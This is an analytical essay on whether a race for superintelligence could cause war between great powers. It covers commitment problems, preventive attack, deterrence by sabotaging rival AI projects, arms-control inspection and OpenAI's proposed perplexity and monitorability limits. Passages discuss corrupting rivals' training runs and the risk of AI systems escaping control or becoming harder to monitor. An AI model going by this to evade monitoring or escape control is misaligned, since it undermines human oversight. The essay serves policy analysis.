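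Fearon sees a historical parallel in the practice of "compensation" among European monarchies. When one state gained territory, the others expected it to let them make gains too. This kept the balance roughly steady and gave them less reason to attack. Such a transfer has to be hard to reverse. Ceding a province works better than closing an arms factory, because the state can reopen the factory as soon as the danger has passed.

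Slowing the shift also helps, provided the delay is long compared with how far ahead governments look. It gives the rising state more time to compensate B while it still has a reason to do so. The compensation has to be large and come early, because B cannot trust a promise to provide it after the shift.

An outside power can cover what A is unable to pay. In the example, A had already handed over everything it had in the first round, and B would have given up its attack in return for another 0.32. A foreign lender could advance A that amount and collect it later, once A was stronger and richer. Powell mentions loans and foreign aid as possible ways to ease the problem. The lender would need some means of making A repay, or it would be relying, as B was, on a promise A might not keep.

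A guarantor could instead promise to punish A if it reopened the terms. This can work between small states, or between a government and rebels, if a stronger power is willing to intervene and has a lasting interest in doing so. But few outsiders could restrain a great power that had just grown stronger, and a guarantor's own strength and interests may change. B would have to judge whether the guarantor would still fight for it years after making the promise.

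## Decisive advantage from AI and promises of restraint

An outside guarantor might restrain a state that had grown somewhat stronger, but not one that had become more powerful than all the others. Oscar Delaney argues in *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* that advanced AI could create such a state. The first country to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) might gain a decisive strategic advantage, and nobody could then punish it for breaking its treaties. Its rivals might welcome its success if they could be sure of keeping their sovereignty and sharing the new wealth. But no promise could guarantee this, so they might prefer to risk a war before that country built ASI.

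### The largest possible shift in power

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes two degrees of military superiority. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its rivals without disarming their nuclear forces, for example by wrecking their infrastructure with a single cyberattack. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would also be safe from nuclear retaliation, perhaps because its AI could locate every rival submarine and mobile launcher, or because the state had developed effective missile defences.

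In their view, the quickest route to a monopoly is AI that does AI research by itself. Ten thousand copies of a system that worked 100 times as fast as a human might speed up progress only tenfold, but even that would fit ten years of advances into one and could turn a small lead into a very large one.

Suppose that state A's chance of winning a war would rise from 0.4 to 0.95 once it had such a system. By the condition for patient states, its rival B gains by fighting now if

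(0.95 − 0.40)(1 − d) > d,

where d is the fraction of the stakes that war destroys. Fighting therefore pays only if d is below about 35%. If war would destroy a fifth of the stakes, B can expect 0.48 from fighting now and can keep at most 0.24 by waiting. If war would destroy half, fighting is worth 0.30 and waiting up to 0.525. Above 50%, as before, fighting never pays.

The damage from a nuclear war between the United States and China would probably exceed that limit, but sabotage would do much less damage. The condition does not fit sabotage exactly, because sabotage delays A without settling who gets the stakes, but a rough calculation shows why B might be tempted to try it. Suppose B expects 0.5 if the balance of power lasts and 0.05 if A gains its advantage. A covert attack on A's computers has a 30% chance of preserving the balance, but it might start a nuclear war worth −1 to B. The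 attack is better than doing nothing as long as B puts the chance of nuclear war below about 11%.

The model's most serious weakness here is that it assumes a later war would destroy as much as a war now. A state with a decisive advantage could win with little destruction, and then the 50% limit would no longer hold. If A could later win 95% of the time with no damage, B could expect to keep only 5% of the stakes by waiting, so it would fight now unless war destroyed about 92% of the stakes.

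The model also overstates B's incentive to fight because it treats the shift as certain. If B sees only a one-in-five chance that A will gain this strength, and expects no change otherwise, the threshold falls from 35% to about 10%. The risk of war therefore depends heavily on whether a decisive advantage is possible and whether governments think it is.

### Whether such an advantage is possible

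Delaney estimates a more than 50% chance that sole possession of ASI would bring a decisive advantage. A reader who had spent some time on the same problem replied with an estimate of under 10%, mainly because nuclear retaliation is so hard to prevent.

Fearon explains why in his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues. A disarming strike would require thousands of steps to go right the first time, and nobody could rehearse it realistically, so even a superintelligent adviser could not reliably estimate its chances of success. The defender can also respond in many ways, such as deploying decoys, choosing its routes at random, or smuggling nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. If AI made the oceans transparent, submarines could move to Lake Superior or Lake Baikal. Economic growth would not remove the problem either, since the United States is vastly richer than North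 Korea and still cannot safely invade it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites other sceptics, including Coates, whose forthcoming work finds a decisive advantage unlikely. Its holder would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a bearable level, and many demanding technical conditions would have to hold at once.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reply to Fearon that a threat can be hard to imagine without being improbable. People who ask whether ASI could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. That is a good reason to avoid certainty, but not evidence that a disarming strike would work. For systems that governments might have in the next few years, Fearon's point about plans that nobody can test seems more persuasive.

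The pace of progress is easier to measure. METR, a group that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon", which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. In March 2025 the leading models had a time horizon of about an hour on tasks that mostly involve software, and METR has found that it doubles within months.

A short lag matters more when the time horizon doubles faster. If Chinese models follow the same trend three to eight months behind and the time horizon doubles every year, they can manage tasks 63% to 84% as long as American models can. If it doubles every six months, the range falls to between 40% and 71%. Rapid doubling therefore supports the idea that a lead of a few months could become important. It is much weaker evidence for military dominance, because a new weapon also needs factories, trials and trained crews, and software progress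 only partly speeds these up.

### Whether leaders would believe in it

A government might attack because it wrongly expected its rival to gain a decisive advantage, or it might ignore a real danger. Karl Mueller, writing in the same volume as Fearon, argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what AI can do.

RAND has studied the resulting danger of war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash, develops a framework of the variables that push states towards preventive attack and applies it to AGI. The newsletter Import AI summarized the message of the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as being that the race makes war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. This is awkward for advisers, because a leader who takes AI more seriously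 may also take a preventive attack more seriously. Mueller recommends that the leading country avoid overselling what AGI will do for its armed forces, though he admits that companies looking for investors have good reasons to oversell it.

*Six ways AI could cause the next big war, and why it probably won't*, a 2025 article by Burdette, Mueller and two colleagues at RAND, argues that such a war is unlikely. Patell and Guest place the article at the low end of the range of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks and colleagues at the high end.

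Rendall and colleagues take an intermediate view. They give several reasons for doubting that a state would attack. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine a state bombing a nuclear power's data centres to halt apparently harmless work. But they point out that the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it could see that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. The United States and China could also fight over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, even if neither attacked over AI.

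History offers some support to both sides, since serious people have found the case for preventive war persuasive but governments have still declined to act on it. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, once proposed a preventive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union, and that American officials in the early 1960s seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. In both cases the rising state built its arsenal without being attacked.

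Beijing does not seem to be thinking this way at present. Rendall and colleagues find no clear public sign that China is trying to reach ASI first, and they cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States have constructed almost the whole story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. Mueller suggests that China might be content to let American companies go first and then put the technology to better use. China would then want to steal American research rather than destroy it. This evidence is reassuring but could go out of date, because one striking demonstration could change a belief in gradual progress.

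### What would make restraint believable

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if it could do so easily. They call such an attack on another state's existence "trampling". Two problems make this difficult. The *power-shift problem* is that a penalty large enough to restrain a government today may be trivial to it once it has a decisive advantage. The *type-shift problem* is that a government's aims may change, because new leaders take office or the same leaders become more ambitious once they have the power.

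To illustrate their formal model with numbers, suppose A and B would each lose 20 in a preventive war, and B would lose 100 if A trampled it. An aggressive A would gain 60 by trampling B, and a restrained A would gain nothing. B does not know which kind it faces. It will attack first if it puts the chance of being trampled above 20%, because its expected loss from waiting would then exceed the 20 it would lose in a war.

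A can try to reassure B by accepting a loss. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of loss, which differ in when A incurs them and whether A's later conduct changes their size.

- *Tying hands* means arranging to pay only if A breaks its promise. A public pledge does this by putting A's reputation at risk. To restrain an aggressive A, the penalty must be at least 60. But voters may not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and foreign governments may no longer be able to.
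- *Sunk costs* fall due at once, whatever A does later. A restrained A would pay up to 20 to avoid a war that costs 20. An aggressive A would pay up to 80, because it would also gain 60 by trampling B. Any payment that a restrained state would make, an aggressive one would make too, so B learns nothing from it.
- *Installment costs* fall due later, again whatever A does. They fail for the same reason.
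- *Reducible costs* work like a deposit that A recovers by keeping its word. A deposit of 60 would remove the aggressive state's reason to attack, without relying on voters or on A's reputation.

A state made rich by AI might willingly forfeit a deposit that looks enormous today, and a state with overwhelming force might take its deposit back. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States broke its promise. This deposit could last indefinitely, but it would give a foreign government power over some of the United States' most valuable equipment.

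A large enough penalty usually works by making aggressive and non-aggressive states behave alike, so B can feel safe without knowing which kind it faces. The two kinds act differently only when an aggressive A fears being overtaken so much that it would rather fight at once than hold an advantage it could not use.

If A's aims can change, the penalty also has to restrain A's future government. Suppose the penalty is large enough to restrain today's leaders but not more aggressive successors. B will still not attack if it thinks the chance of such a change is 20% or less. If it thinks the chance is higher, B attacks even though it believes that A's present leaders are sincere.

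*Foreclosure guarantees* make trampling impossible, so nobody has to judge anyone's sincerity. American AI systems might lack the abilities needed for it, or refuse to help with it even if the government ordered them to. Nobody yet knows how to make refusals fully reliable. Ordinary research could still lead to weapons, and an AI system that refused to trample another country might help build a successor that would not refuse. B would also have to confirm that no secret system existed. A limit that survived every later generation of AI would also be risky, because people might make a bad rule permanent.

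Another version applies to the weapons, such as "active shields" that could fire only in response to an attack. Both sides would have reason to fool such a weapon about who had attacked first, so Patell and Guest think a simpler rule, such as one that disables a missile inside certain borders, might be easier to agree on. Detection of an American first strike could also trigger an automatic penalty, such as cutting the power to important military data centres. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran similarly allowed United Nations sanctions to return unless the Security Council voted otherwise.

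The measures available now are more modest. The United States could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how its AI models should behave. Congress could demand earlier notice of covert operations and forbid the most secretive reporting rules for weapons developed with AI. Presidents could appoint officials with a record of restraint. Some of these steps could backfire. Beijing might, for example, take a new rule about AI-derived weapons as a sign that such weapons were close.

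None of this would satisfy a rival that was certain of being trampled, but real governments are uncertain on several points. Suppose Beijing puts the chance that a decisive advantage is possible at 80%, the chance that the United States is on course to get one at 70%, and the chance that it would then trample China at 50%. Multiplied together, these give a 28% chance of being trampled, which is above the threshold of 20%. To bring the total down to the threshold, American reassurance has to lower only the last figure, from 50% to just under 36%. If Beijing were sure of the first two points, reassurance would have to lower that figure to 20%. A rival that expects to catch up within a few years also needs less reassurance, because the promise has to last only until then.

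This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it implies that promises of restraint could lose force just as they become most important, because progress in AI could remove the uncertainty about whether an advantage is possible and who will get it. Such promises are also less effective at preventing sabotage than at preventing war. If B could stop A's project for certain at a loss of 2, it would do so whenever it put the chance of trampling above 2%.

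### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues want to use that temptation. They propose *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM), in which any state that bids for dominance can expect its rivals to disable its project. The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power can attack the other without being destroyed in return.

The attacks would begin with spying and secretly corrupting training runs, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants. Hendrycks and colleagues think the next step, missile strikes, would probably be unnecessary. They think this form of deterrence already exists, because nobody can fully protect a large AI project. An underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and cost several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal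 staff.

"Superintelligence Strategy" proposes ways to strengthen a standoff in which states deter each other's AI projects by threatening sabotage. States would agree on the steps of escalation, put data centres far from cities, and promise not to fortify them, as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972. Fear of sabotage would also give each side a reason to show the other what it was building. The paper sees the standoff as temporary.

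Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the prediction into three steps and estimates the probability of each. He sees about a 70% chance that China would expect American ASI to disempower it almost entirely. If so, he sees a 60% chance that China would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American development by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are personal judgements, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step towards it is likely.

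Critics have concentrated on the second and third steps. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be good enough to justify starting a war, and no obvious threshold would show when to strike. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what its aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot one down, and is probably more careful as a result.

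Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM each side would have to be ready to strike first on uncertain evidence. *Against racing to AGI* adds that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain.

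Small, deniable attacks pose the opposite problem. Mueller points out that threats of retaliation work poorly against a state that expects to escape blame. Threats of merely equal retaliation also work poorly, because a state that is losing the race might gladly accept damage to its own weaker programme in exchange for damage to the leader's. MAIM therefore seems most plausible for covert attacks that cause short delays, and much less plausible for a long halt. It also conflicts with another aim of Hendrycks and colleagues, keeping powerful models out of terrorists' hands, because defences weak enough to let in a rival's spies may let in others too.

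### What each proposal asks a state to trust

Mazarr's own proposal, *Resilient Equilibrium*, would have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He does not expect the promise to be enough, so each country would also watch the other closely, keep investing so that it did not fall far behind, and protect its society and its AI industry well enough to withstand an attack and retaliate.

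The plan depends on his forecast that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps, at different times in different fields, so that no single moment will allow one state to dominate. METR's steady doublings are consistent with many small steps, but less so with his expectation that the steps will leave plenty of time to react.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes an approach that requires even less from a rival. The strategy is to make the American AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to win the AI race or slow it down.

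States could also prevent the shift in power, rather than make it safer, by keeping their AI capabilities roughly balanced or by agreeing not to build superintelligence at all.

| Proposal | What a state has to trust | Main danger if that trust is misplaced |
|---|---|---|
| Threatened sabotage (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Its spies will find a dangerous project in time, and the rival will not answer sabotage with war | A secret breakthrough or a rapid escalation |
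| Restraint by the leading state (Patell and Guest) | The leader's future governments will remain bound by its promise | The loss of its independence |
| Mutual restraint and resilience (Mazarr) | Progress will be gradual enough for it to keep up | A sudden lead that it has promised not to attack |
| Riding out the transition (Frelinger and Mueller) | Its own defences will hold | Weapons it did not prepare for |
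| Balanced capabilities | Both sides can measure AI power and will not hide a lead | A hidden advantage |
| Not building superintelligence | No state or company is building it in secret | A secret project that wins, or that loses control |

A balance would have to keep shifts in power small enough to meet the shifting-power condition. If war would destroy 10% of the stakes, patient states can tolerate a shift of up to about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning. But AI power is hard to measure, as Rendall and colleagues also stress, so two governments could disagree about whether the balance still held. The leader would also have to give up some of its lead. Patell and Guest mention controls built into AI chips as one way to enforce such a limit, though the technology may take several years to develop.

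Hendrycks and colleagues consider a voluntary halt hopeless, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and each side would suspect the other of secret work. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build ASI on widely available hardware. But even a leader that sincerely intends to respect its rivals' sovereignty can lose control of its own AI, a danger that a halt would address and promises of restraint do not.

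Rendall and colleagues therefore favour cooperation on safety research, which could succeed even if everything else failed. No state gains when its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about preventing that. During the Cold War the United States gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. It could do so without trusting Soviet intentions, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been aimed at American cities.

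## What it costs to arm and to inspect

Fearon's formula includes the costs of war but leaves out those of peace. Rivals at peace usually pay for forces strong enough to deter each other, and they lose that money whether or not they fight. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) put the world's military spending in 2016 at about 2.2% of its output. In *Arming Costs Humanity More Than War*, Coe and Dalton (2023) compared military budgets with losses from war, which they projected from battle deaths and from case studies of particular wars, and found that arming cost more.

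### When peace costs more than war

Suppose two powers are in a dispute, and deterring each other uses up 25% of the value at stake every year. A war would permanently destroy 15% of that yearly value, but the winner would have no rival left and could stop arming. With even odds of winning, each side expects war to yield 42.5% of the original value a year, so it won't accept less in a peaceful settlement. Together they need 85%, but peace leaves only 75% to divide, so no peaceful split can satisfy both.

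In general, if arming uses up a fraction m of the stakes, a zone of agreement exists only if

m ≤ cA + cB.

Powell raised this possibility in 2006. In *Economic Origins of War and Peace* (2012), Coe developed it under the name "costly peace" and applied it to particular wars.

The result depends on war ending the need to arm. If the winner had only an even chance of being able to disarm, fighting would give the two sides an expected combined 0.725 a year, less than the 0.75 from peace. In this example, war is the better choice only if that chance exceeds 60%. Trade also favours peace. Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2025), in *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace*, model two countries that can save future arming costs by fighting but lose their trade with each other. If trade added 0.12 a year to the 0.75, peace would be worth 0.87, and there would again be terms that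 both sides prefer to war.

The cost of staying armed can make war better than peace for both sides, even though both would do better if neither armed. Suppose two states divide stakes of 1 in each of two rounds. Arming costs each state 0.12 a round, and a war would cost each 0.10. If both arm or neither does, each has an even chance of winning a war, so they split the stakes equally in peace. A state that arms alone can get three-quarters. Without arms, each would receive 1 over the two rounds. But a state that arms alone gains 0.25 in a round at a cost of 0.12, and one that fails to match an armed rival loses 0.25, so both arm. Two rounds of armed peace are then worth 0.76 to each. Fighting in the first round is worth an average of 0.78 to each, because the winner takes the stakes in both rounds and neither state arms in the second, which saves each 0.12, more than the 0.10 cost of the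 war.

Coe cites a related model by Branislav Slantchev, in which the burden of peace is the debt that states took on to arm. Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1, and each owes foreign lenders 0.20. In peace both repay, which leaves them 0.60 to divide. If a war destroys 0.15 and the loser defaults, only the winner repays, and the two can expect 0.65 between them. War leaves the states with more in total because the loser's lenders are not repaid.

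Coe's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States contained Iraq with sanctions, no-fly zones, troops stationed nearby and occasional air strikes. These measures could keep Iraq from acquiring nuclear weapons, but only as long as Washington kept paying for them. Coe argues that war came when the expected cost of containment seemed to exceed the expected cost of an invasion. The occupation lasted more than eight years and cost far more than American officials had forecast. Officials probably got the comparison wrong, but it may still explain their decision.

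Coe concludes that preventing a war of this kind can leave the rivals worse off unless it also makes peace cheaper. In the first example, outsiders could prevent the war by threatening sanctions that raised its cost from 15% to 26%, but the two states would then have 0.75 a year to share instead of 0.85. This calculation covers only losses that the two governments count as their own.

### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much

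An arms control agreement would let rival states keep the peace while spending less on weapons. Coe and Vaynman argue that such agreements are rare partly because inspections can reveal military weaknesses. They find the usual explanation, that each side fears the other will cheat in secret, incomplete because a state can prove it is not arming by letting inspectors in. But a visit to check that a base holds no banned missiles may also reveal how to attack the base.

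A deal therefore has to pass two tests, which a simplified example can show. Suppose state B promises not to arm and state A inspects. B would gain 0.30 by arming undetected and lose 0.20 if caught. The minimum adequate inspection gives A a 60% chance of catching B, because B's expected loss from arming (0.6 × 0.20) then equals its expected gain (0.4 × 0.30). At that chance or higher, B keeps its promise.

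Without inspections, A could expect 0.40 from a war, compared with 0.55 under the deal. Inspections raise the value of war to A because they reveal B's defences. If each ten percentage points of detection add 0.02 to that value, A will keep the peace as long as the detection rate is no higher than 75%. B can't tolerate a higher rate and A needs at least 60%, so any rate in that range will support a deal. If each ten points add 0.03 instead, B's limit falls to 50%. At the 60% A needs, it would then gain more from attacking than from the deal, so no deal is possible.

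The temptation to cheat does not by itself prevent a deal. If B's gain from cheating rose to 0.50, a detection rate of 71% would still deter B, and B could safely allow that rate if inspections revealed nothing else. Coe and Vaynman prove that without the conflict between transparency and security, a deal is always available, however great the temptation. They show in an appendix that this also holds when both sides can arm.

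Some agreements need no inspectors because spies and satellites already provide enough information. Warships are easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons, which are small and look like civilian software. A limit of 100 nuclear warheads also needs less checking than a ban, because one hidden bomb matters more when the rival has none. The danger of inspection depends on the state as well as the weapon. A country with a free press and privately owned factories has fewer secrets near the inspected sites than one where the army runs the factories and helps keep the government in power.

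### Iraq, the interwar years and the Cold War

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, so American officials concluded that it was hiding something. Coe and Vaynman argue that it was mostly hiding Saddam Hussein himself. He lived in palaces large enough to conceal weapons work, and the office that had concealed the weapons programmes also provided his bodyguards. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and his officials discuss whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

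The tapes and Iraq's choice of which sites to close are strong evidence of the fear, but weaker evidence for Coe and Vaynman's claim that the war would not have happened without it. Coe's earlier study notes that Saddam opened Iraq to inspectors in 2002, once the American threat became credible, and the invasion still followed. Coe and Vaynman could answer that only permanent and nearly unlimited access would have satisfied Washington. A lapse in inspections would have let Iraq restart its programmes, as it planned to do when sanctions ended.

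Between the world wars, the naval treaties limited battleships without inspections, since battleships took years to build and spies could watch the shipyards. The same governments failed to limit armies and air forces. A country with conscription could expand its army quickly, and a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked for this, as they had in defeated Germany, and France insisted on inspections. Britain refused because its stocks of war material had fallen so low that it relied on keeping the shortage secret. It was hiding this weakness partly from its friend France, whose border with Germany it had guaranteed. Inspections would have shown how little that guarantee was worth.

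During the Cold War, talks on freezing nuclear forces failed in 1964, but the superpowers limited their long-range missiles in 1972. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could count missiles in fixed silos. Satellites could not reliably follow the mobile intermediate-range missiles that Reagan and Gorbachev gave up in 1987. In the early 1980s the United States had proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its most secret factories. The final treaty allowed more limited inspections. At one production site, for example, a sensor showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Soviet leaders had also come to believe that their generals used secrecy more to hide their own incompetence than to protect the country.

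These three arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The theory might explain that share, but other obstacles were also present in each race. The change of Soviet leadership in 1985 fits Vaynman's argument, in a 2026 book, that political upheaval at home can make arms control possible. An analysis in War on the Rocks looks beyond the American-Russian record and finds that agreements are possible even in tense times, though it too describes a trade-off between transparency and secrecy.

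### The Baruch Plan and the order of steps

Two governments can agree on what to inspect and still disagree about which of them must act first. In June 1946 the United States had a few atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had none. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the new United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity and inspect the rest. Under his plan, no great power could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only after the controls were working.

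Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, and then work out the controls. In December the commission backed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not put the plan into effect without Soviet consent. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

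Each side's order of steps would have left the other exposed. Baruch's would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and hand over its nuclear programme while the United States still had bombs. Inspectors would also have learned where Soviet industry was, which American bomber crews badly wanted to know. Gromyko's would have required the United States to give up its monopoly before anyone could check for a secret Soviet project.

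Breaking a deal into small exchanges can help. Suppose completing a deal is worth 0.10 to each side, but if one side moves first and its rival then stops, the first side loses 0.40 and the rival gains 0.40. Neither will move first in a single large exchange, because the rival would gain more by stopping. If they divide it into five equal exchanges, a side that stops gains only 0.08 and gives up 0.10, so both carry on. Baruch's plan did have stages, but the United States would give up its bombs only near the end. Some steps are also hard to divide or undo, since American scientists would keep the know-how they had acquired and inspectors would remember what they had mapped in the Soviet Union.

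Perhaps no sequence would have worked. Stalin had begun a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, and many in Congress did not want to give up the American one. A government that does not want a deal can use a dispute over sequence as a respectable reason to refuse it. If sequence had been the real obstacle, the two governments would probably have been interested in smaller, simultaneous steps, but neither showed much interest in 1946.

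### What inspectors could check in AI

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines technologies with both civilian and military uses, and helps explain why AI is a hard case. If the two uses are hard to tell apart, inspectors need to see more. Inspections also reveal more sensitive information when the technology is used throughout the economy and the armed forces. AI has both features, because the same data centre can train a chatbot, design drugs and plan a cyberattack.

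A limit on AI development could involve four kinds of checks.

| What is checked | What it can show | What it may expose |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | How much computing power a state has | Military stocks and suppliers |
| Data centres | Where the computing power is and how much electricity it uses | Targets for sabotage, and other customers' work |
| Training runs | How much computing went into a model | Training methods, data and perhaps the model itself |
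| Finished models | What a model can do | Weak points, and secret abilities such as hacking |

The third check carries a risk of theft that inspecting battleships did not, because a spy who copies a model's weights takes the whole weapon.

Some of these checks are possible now. Satellites can find the largest data centres, which need a lot of power and cooling, but cannot show what the chips inside are doing. Inspectors could count chips on site and compare the totals with sales records, but they could miss smuggled chips in an undeclared building. American and British government institutes already test Chinese models whose weights are public. These tests require no access to China, but they reveal nothing about models that Chinese companies keep private.

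Checking a training run without learning its secrets is much harder. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), Mauricio Baker and colleagues at RAND concluded that states could eventually combine six largely independent methods. One uses security features built into chips, two use separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three rely on people, such as whistleblowers. But engineers had yet to build or stress-test many of the necessary devices. As with the missile sensor of 1987, the aim is a device that reveals only what the inspector needs to know, in this case whether a run exceeded the limit. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not tampered with the device.

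Data centres can be built faster than battleships could. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) cites Epoch AI's finding that the fastest construction of a leading data centre took about four months. A state might therefore go from compliance to a serious violation between two yearly inspections. If the violation could bring a decisive advantage, inspection would have to be very good to be adequate.

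The money spent on inspection matters less. In the race model, an inspection bill of v, as a share of the stakes, changes the condition for a deal to

r(1 + 2D) ≥ 2g + v.

With D = 1 and g = 0.1, a cost of 0.04 raises the necessary risk of disaster from about 7% to 8%. Coe and Vaynman similarly treat inspectors' budgets as negligible next to the cost of arming.

### What a limit would measure

Most proposals would limit the computing power used to train a model, because chips and electricity are physical and inspectors can measure them. But the same computing power produces a better model every year as methods improve. Finke accepts that such a limit would slow AI development rather than stop it.

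OpenAI has suggested measuring something closer to ability. On November 22, 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on common limits based on *perplexity* and other measurements, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, called for limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. These limits could rise as safety methods improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one.

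Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. Models read text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose a model gave the three tokens that actually came next probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their geometric average is 1/4, and perplexity is 1 divided by that average, or 4. The model did as well as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens.

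A model's perplexity depends on how it divides up the text. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each giving it an overall probability of 1 in 2²⁴. The one that splits the passage into 12 tokens has a perplexity of 4, and the one that splits it into eight has a perplexity of 8. Testers could correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but they would still have to agree on the text and make sure no model had seen it in training.

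Pachocki concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI published its past scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders cannot check them.

A limit based on perplexity could push developers towards methods that produce gains in ability that perplexity misses, possibly including reinforcement learning, in which a model improves through trial and reward. The naval treaties similarly reduced spending on large warships while other kinds of arming continued.

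Inspectors can measure a model's perplexity by giving it fresh text and recording the probabilities it assigns, without seeing its weights or the training methods. The inspection therefore poses little security risk. But it may often miss violations, because a developer could submit a weaker model and keep the best one hidden. A perplexity limit would work better alongside checks on computing power, which could reveal a hidden model.

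The proposal is also unfinished. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on *monitorability*, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing, because it finds that more capable models are harder to monitor. Pachocki's example is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning that a model writes out. International Business Times, citing Reuters, notes that he did not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Companies can also face the problem that inspections are meant to solve between states. OpenAI says it paused training of its most capable models in September without knowing whether other laboratories applied similar standards, and that the pause hurt its competitive position.

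### How a limit would end

A government will hesitate to accept a limit on AI if it cannot tell when the limit will end. Finke's July 2026 paper examines this problem through a hypothetical cap on training computation, signed by the NATO countries and China, with no technical means of stopping a violator. States would comply mainly to protect their reputations.

Finke examined treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, the climate and the ozone layer. None specified the conditions for declaring its goal achieved and ending the whole treaty. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state could leave. Finke then graded seven possible arrangements on four criteria, listed here in Finke's ranking from most to least important. "Accuracy" means that the limit loosens only when the danger has really fallen.

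| Arrangement | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition for loosening | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
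| Leaving the conditions for later | Not graded | High | Not graded | Medium |

Finke recommends combining a five-year term with conditions for raising the limit, which a new organization would propose during that term. The conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. After extraordinary events, a state could withdraw with four months' notice.

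Writing the conditions later makes sense, because nobody yet knows what evidence would show that a very capable system was safe. But it leaves the plan's central element without a grade for accuracy, the criterion Finke ranks first. It also postpones the hardest bargaining to a date when either side can resume the race if talks fail. A state that expected to win that race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the agreement to expire. Finke recognizes that fixed time limits carry a related danger, because developers who expect a limit to lapse can spend its last years preparing for that. Five years of better methods and stockpiled chips could then produce a sudden jump in ability, which is the kind of shift in power that makes promises hard to keep.

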